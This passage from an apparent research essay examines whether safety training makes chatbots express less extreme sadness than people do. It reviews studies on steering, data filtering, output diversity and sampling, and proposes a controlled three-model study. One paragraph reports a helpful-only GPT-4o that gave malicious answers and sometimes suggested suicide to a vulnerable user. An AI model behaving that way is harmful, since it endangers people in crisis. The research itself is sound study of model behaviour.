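| Feelings | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.54) | 0.89 (0.62 to 1.16) |
| Hope and optimism | 0.29 (0.08 to 0.50) | 0.63 (0.32 to 0.94) |

This experiment comes closer to testing the safety-training claim than any described so far. Reducing the safety effect made the models' answers about emotion more like people's, but answers can become more human without becoming sadder. Under the second intervention, the models' answers expressed more happiness, satisfaction, hope and optimism. When asked how much control they had over their lives, the original models averaged 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1, while people averaged 0.54. Reducing the safety effect raised the models' average to 0.18, and strengthening consciousness claims raised it to 0.46.

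On these questions, the original models were less positive than people. Kim and colleagues suggest that training models to deny being conscious may give them more negative dispositions. That would be the opposite of suppressing sadness, and it resembles the shift towards "gloomy" and "brooding" that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude.

The survey prompt allowed models to decline by choosing the neutral option if they had any reservations, which could also explain the result. A cautious model would choose that option more often, so making it less cautious could bring its answers closer to people's without changing the mood it expresses. Kim and colleagues could test this by removing the permission to decline from the prompt and repeating the survey.

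The intervention might also miss the safety training that matters for grief. The researchers used harmful requests to find the activity to reduce, and 89% of those requests concerned malicious uses. What a model learns from examples about suicidal users could depend on other activity. The intervention may also change more than safety, as can happen with helpful-only models. The models only chose survey answers, so the study did not test whether they would have written a rawer funeral letter.

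Refusal and emotional tone may be connected. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that refusal wording was more common when arousal was lower.

### What developers ask for

Researchers who experiment on safety training have to decide which training examples count as safety examples. Calm responses are hard to classify because developers have several reasons to want chatbots to be calm.

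OpenAI mostly treats an assistant's emotional tone as a matter of style. For example, optimism is an adjustable default. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) likewise lists risky situations and sensitive topics separately from default behaviours such as personality and style when it describes the company's Model Spec. OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes to the guidance on teenagers' relationships with chatbots, false premises and the model's own limits, but none on how sad a character may sound.

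In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's main document on Claude's behaviour, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out a vision for Claude's character and say that the document plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic also describes post-training as teaching a model to play a character, typically an AI assistant. If Claude learns composure as part of that character, removing the examples about suicide and self-harm from its training would leave the composure in place.

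Kim and colleagues at Google describe preventing models from claiming consciousness or emotions as a central aim of alignment for chatbots in social roles such as tutor or romantic partner. They argue that such claims can reinforce users' delusions, make manipulation easier and lead people to trust chatbots too much. This is the researchers' view, not company policy. On this view, some of the restraint in how chatbots express emotion would be a deliberate result of safety training.

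A developer might also reward calm because it helps users, whether or not anyone is in danger. Ben-Zion and colleagues compare chatbots with therapists, who stay composed while a patient relives a trauma so that the treatment can work.

These motives can overlap within a single training set. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) made models refuse more harmful requests by training them on personality statements, including some about calmness. Two experimenters trying to remove the safety examples from this set could reach different conclusions about the same model, because one might remove those statements while the other kept them as character training.

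## Other explanations and a study that could separate them

Even a perfect list of safety examples would not rule out other reasons a chatbot might express less extreme sadness than people do. A developer may have filtered raw grief out of the pretraining data. Later training makes a model's answers more alike, whatever their mood. Many of the example answers used in training come from earlier chatbots. A consumer product can also add instructions or filters that its users never see.

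### Filtered pretraining data

A model that has seen little raw grief in training may write little of it. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models to find out how developers remove harmful text. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 did not mention such filtering. The researchers then ran seven common filters on web pages and counted how many sentences naming people each one removed.

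| Type of filter | Sentences removed |
|---|---|
| Three toxicity classifiers | 0.1–0.9% |
| Two lists of offensive words | 0.4–4.2% |
| Two "quality" filters | 11–45% |

Quality filters keep pages that resemble a trusted source, such as Wikipedia. A bereaved parent's blog doesn't look much like an encyclopedia, so these filters might remove more raw grief than toxicity filters do. *AboutMe* (2024) didn't measure grief, but it tested ten quality and language filters on personal websites and found that the quality filters removed pages at different rates depending on the topic and the owner's occupation.

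Text about self-harm often survives filtering. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label three million pages from three web collections. Harmful self-harm pages, such as those that romanticise suicide or promote extreme dieting, made up 0.9% of Common Crawl, which is largely unfiltered, compared with 0.4% of C4 and 1.6% of FineWeb, which are filtered. The filters mainly targeted sexual and hateful words, and sexual pages were less common in the filtered collections, at 0.5% of C4 and 0.9% of FineWeb, compared with 2.2% of Common Crawl. The self-harm figures are rough, because in a test against expert labels, only 59% of the pages GPT-4o put in this category belonged there.

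Base models can still produce such text. Mendu and colleagues gave six of them openings that were harmless or only discussed self-harm, and about 15% of the continuations turned harmful. This was the highest rate among the five kinds of harm they tested.

Some developers now rewrite harmful pages instead of only deleting them. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), the rewritten passages explain the harm. If a developer turned a despairing post into an explanation of suicide risk, a model trained on that text would learn about despair from a counsellor's point of view.

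It is also uncertain how long the effects of filtering last. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering durably kept dangerous biological knowledge out of a model but does not seem to prevent toxicity as durably. Despair is probably more like toxicity, since it is a way of writing rather than a body of specialist facts.

Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues' base models wrote too little fear but not too little sadness, so their results only partly fit this explanation.

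### Narrower output

Post-training could also make extreme sadness rarer by making all unusual writing rarer. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, gave four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model the first 40% to 90% of published stories and compared the continuations with the authors' own. The versions were the base model and the models saved after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. A classifier labelled the emotion of each sentence. These are the results for stories from *The New Yorker*:

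| Share of sentences | People | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict (anger, annoyance, disapproval, disgust) | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base model wrote far more conflict than people did, and the final model wrote far less. However, the base model's sentences averaged about 41 words, compared with about 16 for people's, so each had more room for emotional wording, which may have inflated the base model's figures.

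The share of sentences expressing sadness or loss, however, stayed fairly stable after supervised fine-tuning, as did the share expressing warmth, so the later stages did not reduce every emotion equally. Sadness could still have fallen during supervised fine-tuning, when Olmo 3's unsafe answers dropped steeply. Sad sentences could also have become milder without changing the measured share, because the classifier did not rate their intensity. It was particularly poor at finding grief, missing all four examples in a test set of 1,000 sentences.

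In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much variety each post-training stage removed from the answers of smaller Olmo 3 models. They had each model answer every prompt 16 times and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows changes as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks. Think models reason before they answer, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models skip supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

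| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

In creative writing, the final Think and Instruct models lost about 63% of the base model's variety, but a model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero models kept nearly all the variety, but the judge preferred their stories only about half the time. A developer who trains a model to write better stories could therefore reduce its variety without trying to make it safer.

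Letters can be less varied without being less distressed, since 16 nearly identical letters could all be desolate. Google's Gemma models illustrate this. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, measured how surprising an author's next sentence was to a model, compared with the model's own. A ratio of 2 means the author's sentence was twice as surprising.

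| Model | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.33 | 3.60 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.17 | 2.13 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.12 | 2.07 |

Post-training made Gemma's stories much more predictable, but Soligo and colleagues found that it also increased the distress Gemma expressed when users rejected its answers. Although the tasks differ, post-training can evidently make a model more predictable without making it calmer.

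### Sampling settings

The software that runs a model can also remove unusual wording. At each step the model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software draws one. A *temperature* below 1 makes likely words even likelier by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to 1. *Top-p sampling* then keeps only the likeliest words, just enough for their probabilities to add up to *p*. Suppose the mother's letter has reached "I lay on the hall floor and", and the model has four candidates:

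| Next word | Original probability | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| wept | 60% | 77% | 77% |
| prayed | 25% | 18% | 18% |
| listened | 11% | 5% | 5% |
| howled | 4% | 0.8% | 0% |

Karouzos and colleagues used both settings for every model. With both, the model never writes that the mother howls. They would also remove a rare joyful word. Sui turned top-p sampling off because it would have artificially widened the gap between models and people.

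Milička and colleagues found no systematic difference in style between temperatures of 0 and 1. But they measured overall grammar and vocabulary, which could stay the same even if a few extreme words disappeared.

### Text written by earlier chatbots

New models learn partly from text written by older ones. The Think models' supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples written by only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models trained on about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Karouzos and colleagues think the narrower source explains why the Think models lost so much more variety at this stage. The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model and typically regained 40% of the variety it had lost, so a broader set of examples can apparently reverse some of the loss.

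Small losses could accumulate over several generations of models. In the earlier bell-curve example, 228 of every 10,000 human texts were extremely sad. If each generation kept the same average but had a spread 10% smaller than the last, the number would fall to 131, then 68, then 30.

Base models can also be trained on chatbot text, because people post it on the web. Milička and colleagues say they can't rule this out for recent base models such as Llama. They compare OpenAI's older davinci-002 to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which is free of radioactive contamination. A recent base model may therefore already have some of a chatbot's restraint, which would make the effect of post-training look smaller than it is.

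Recycled text also makes this explanation harder to separate from the safety-training claim, because the restraint a new model learns from that text may come from an older model's safety training.

### Hidden instructions and output filters

When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo ChatGPT's long system prompt, its style changed so much that it was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with a short prompt. But GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and the researchers did not measure emotion.

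An output filter, like the one that deleted simulated patients' answers in *The Average Patient*, can also make extreme sadness rarer in the text users see. Suppose 8% of a model's letters are extremely sad, and a filter blocks half of those and 1% of the rest. Only 4.2% of the letters that reach users will then be extremely sad, although the model hasn't changed.

### What each explanation predicts

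Several of these causes could operate at the same time, so a study needs a control for each. The table also includes the explanations from earlier sections.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Adding safety examples makes extreme sadness rarer, even in a character's voice | Train two models that differ only in their safety examples |
| Measurement error | The gap changes when people do the scoring | Have people rate all the texts without knowing who wrote them |
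| Sample selection | The gap shrinks when the human writers are not a self-selected group | Give the same prompts to randomly recruited people |
| Helper's role and default tone | The assistant's voice is mild, but a character's voice or a short instruction brings back raw sadness | Test both voices, with and without a request for raw emotion |
| Rater preference | Sadness falls during preference training even without safety pairs | Score the helpful-only model before and after preference training |
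| Style and character training | The model stays composed without its safety examples | Keep the style examples in both models |
| Uninformative prompts | Texts become more varied when prompts describe different people | Use a different, detailed situation for each text |
| Pretraining filters | The base model is already mild | Score the base model, and train small base models with and without the filter |
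| Narrower output and sampling settings | Extreme anger and joy fall along with extreme sadness | Score all three emotions, with temperature 1 and no top-p cut-off |
| Recycled chatbot text | Models are milder when their examples come from a mild chatbot | Replace chatbot-written examples with human-written ones |
| Product instructions and filters | The consumer product writes more mildly than the model alone | Run the model directly, without a system prompt or filter |

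### Building the three models

The central comparison needs three models from one pretraining run: a base model, a helpful-only model and a model with safety data added. Since all three share the same pretraining data, filtering that data cannot explain differences between them.

The helpful-only GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* is an example of the second model. OpenAI's researchers removed the safety data and also rewarded the model for answering every request. It gave malicious or unethical answers 7% of the time on a set of test prompts, sometimes suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. A helpful-only version of another model, o3-mini, still refused some requests, so researchers need to check how much safety behaviour remains after they remove the safety data.

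A study of sadness would be better without the extra reward for answering everything. Both post-trained models should receive the same training, except that the helpful-only model should get ordinary examples in place of the safety examples and safety-related preference pairs, to keep the amount of training equal. Some examples will be hard to classify, such as a consoling reply to someone who is grieving but in no danger. The researchers could train one helpful-only model with these borderline examples and another without them, then see whether the result changes.

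Open models make this affordable. OLMo's developers publish its training data and its checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after each stage. The checkpoints alone show when expressed sadness falls but not which examples caused the drop, because each stage mixes safety data with other data. Li, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their study, and *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) makes the same point about OLMo 2. With the training data, researchers can return to the base checkpoint and repeat post-training without the safety examples.

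### Prompts, human texts and ratings

A base model needs a prompt that it will continue as a letter, such as a heading and the first few words. *Mind the Gap* (2025) solved a similar problem by giving base and instruct models the openings of human stories. It also tested the instruct models in their usual chat format, which typically made their stories even less varied. The post-trained models in the proposed study should write letters in both formats, so that an effect of the chat format isn't mistaken for an effect of training.

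The character prompts would ask for letters in the voices of people who are grieving, furious or overjoyed. To test the assistant's own voice, the models would reply to messages from people in similar situations. Recruited people would write letters and replies from the same prompts, at similar lengths. They should write in supervised sessions, because some might otherwise use a chatbot. Nieth and colleagues avoided this problem by using only human texts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

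They also measured how much samples of human writing differ from each other. In the proposed study, researchers could repeatedly split the human letters into two random halves and compare the halves' tail rates. A gap between a model and people would need to exceed almost all of these chance differences.

Raters would then score every text from 0 to 10 for sadness, anger and joy without knowing its source. The researchers should tell them that quietly expressed despair can score as high as loud despair. Before anyone sees the models' texts, the researchers would set a threshold for each emotion, such as the score that 10% of a separate set of human letters exceed. They would also decide how to treat refusals, since leaving them out could hide an effect of safety training.

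### Working out safety training's share

Suppose the threshold for sadness is passed by 8% of the base model's letters, 3% of the helpful-only model's, and 2% of those from the model trained with safety data. The effects are easier to combine as odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that a letter passes.

| Model | Tail rate | Odds | Change in odds from previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8% | 0.087 | – |
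| Helpful-only | 3% | 0.031 | × 0.36 |
| With safety data | 2% | 0.020 | × 0.66 |

The two changes multiply, so their logarithms add. Safety data's share of the total fall in log-odds is

$$
\frac{\ln 0.66}{\ln 0.36 + \ln 0.66} \approx \frac{-0.42}{-1.03 - 0.42} \approx 29\%
$$

In this example, safety data contribute to the dampening, but the rest of post-training accounts for most of it. Safety data account for one percentage point out of six, or 17%, but this share would be different on another scale, so the researchers should publish the tail rates as well as the share.

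They would also need about 3,800 letters from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 3% and 2%. Even with 4,000 from each, the 95% confidence interval for the 29% share would run from about 12% to 45%. To reduce the work, a model judge could screen the letters first. People would then rate every letter the judge classified as fairly sad, plus a random sample of the others to estimate how many extreme letters the judge missed.

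### Training order and interactions between stages

The 29% figure is the safety data's share when they come last. Suppose the researchers also trained the base model on the safety data alone, and 4% of its letters passed the threshold. The drop from 8% to 4% would account for 51% of the total fall in log-odds, so the safety data's share would be 51% if they came first. Neither figure is more correct, so researchers could report both, or the average of 40%.

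Developers sometimes train such a safety-only model anyway. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a separate safety model from the same pretrained checkpoint, then merging what it learned with the abilities of a model trained by large-scale reinforcement learning. A developer that works this way already has rough versions of all four models: the base model, one with mainly general training, one with safety training, and one with both.

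Pretraining can also change how much effect later training has. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small OLMo models on clean web text, with or without added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content. They scored the toxicity of the models' writing from 0 to 100 before and after post-training with DPO.

| Pretraining data | Base model | After DPO |
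|---|---|---|
| No 4chan posts | 41.4 | 38.9 |
| 10% 4chan posts | 49.5 | 27.5 |

DPO lowered toxicity by 2.5 points in the first model and by 22 in the second, which had more toxic pretraining data but ended up less toxic. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model exposed to more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, which makes it easier for later training to suppress. If raw grief works the same way, safety data might have a large effect on a model pretrained on many grief forums and hardly any effect on one whose pretraining data was heavily filtered. The 29% would then apply only to the base model in the study.

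A base model may not be free of safety training either. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tests adding safety data at different points in pretraining and finds benefits from adding it at the start or a fifth of the way through. If a developer does this, the base model will already show some of the effect of safety training, and the proposed study will underestimate how much safety training contributes.

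### Results that would refute the hypothesis

The dampening claim would fail if the finished model wrote extremely sad letters as often as people do. The post-training claim would fail if the base model wrote them as rarely as the finished model does.

The crucial test of the safety-training claim is to compare the helpful-only model with the model with safety data. If their tail rates were practically the same, safety data would not be causing the dampening in that model. A statistically insignificant difference would not be enough to show this, since a small study could easily miss a real effect. The researchers should decide beforehand how small a difference counts as practically none. If they chose odds within 25% of each other, they would need more than 5,000 letters from each model, even if both tail rates came out at exactly 3%. The claim would also fail if safety data made extreme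 sadness more common.

Other results would narrow the hypothesis without refuting it. If safety data made extreme joy and anger rarer by as much as extreme sadness, its effect would be on extreme emotion in general. If it affected only how the chatbot writes as itself, it could not explain why the chatbot's funeral letters are mild or its simulated patients unconvincing.

The researchers could also train a fourth model, replacing the safety examples with equally calm answers about harmless subjects such as cooking. If its letters were as mild as those of the model trained on safety data, the calm tone of the safety examples would be enough to explain their effect.

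The study should cover at least two model families. Post-training increased expressed distress in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo, so the result for one family could be the opposite of the result for another.
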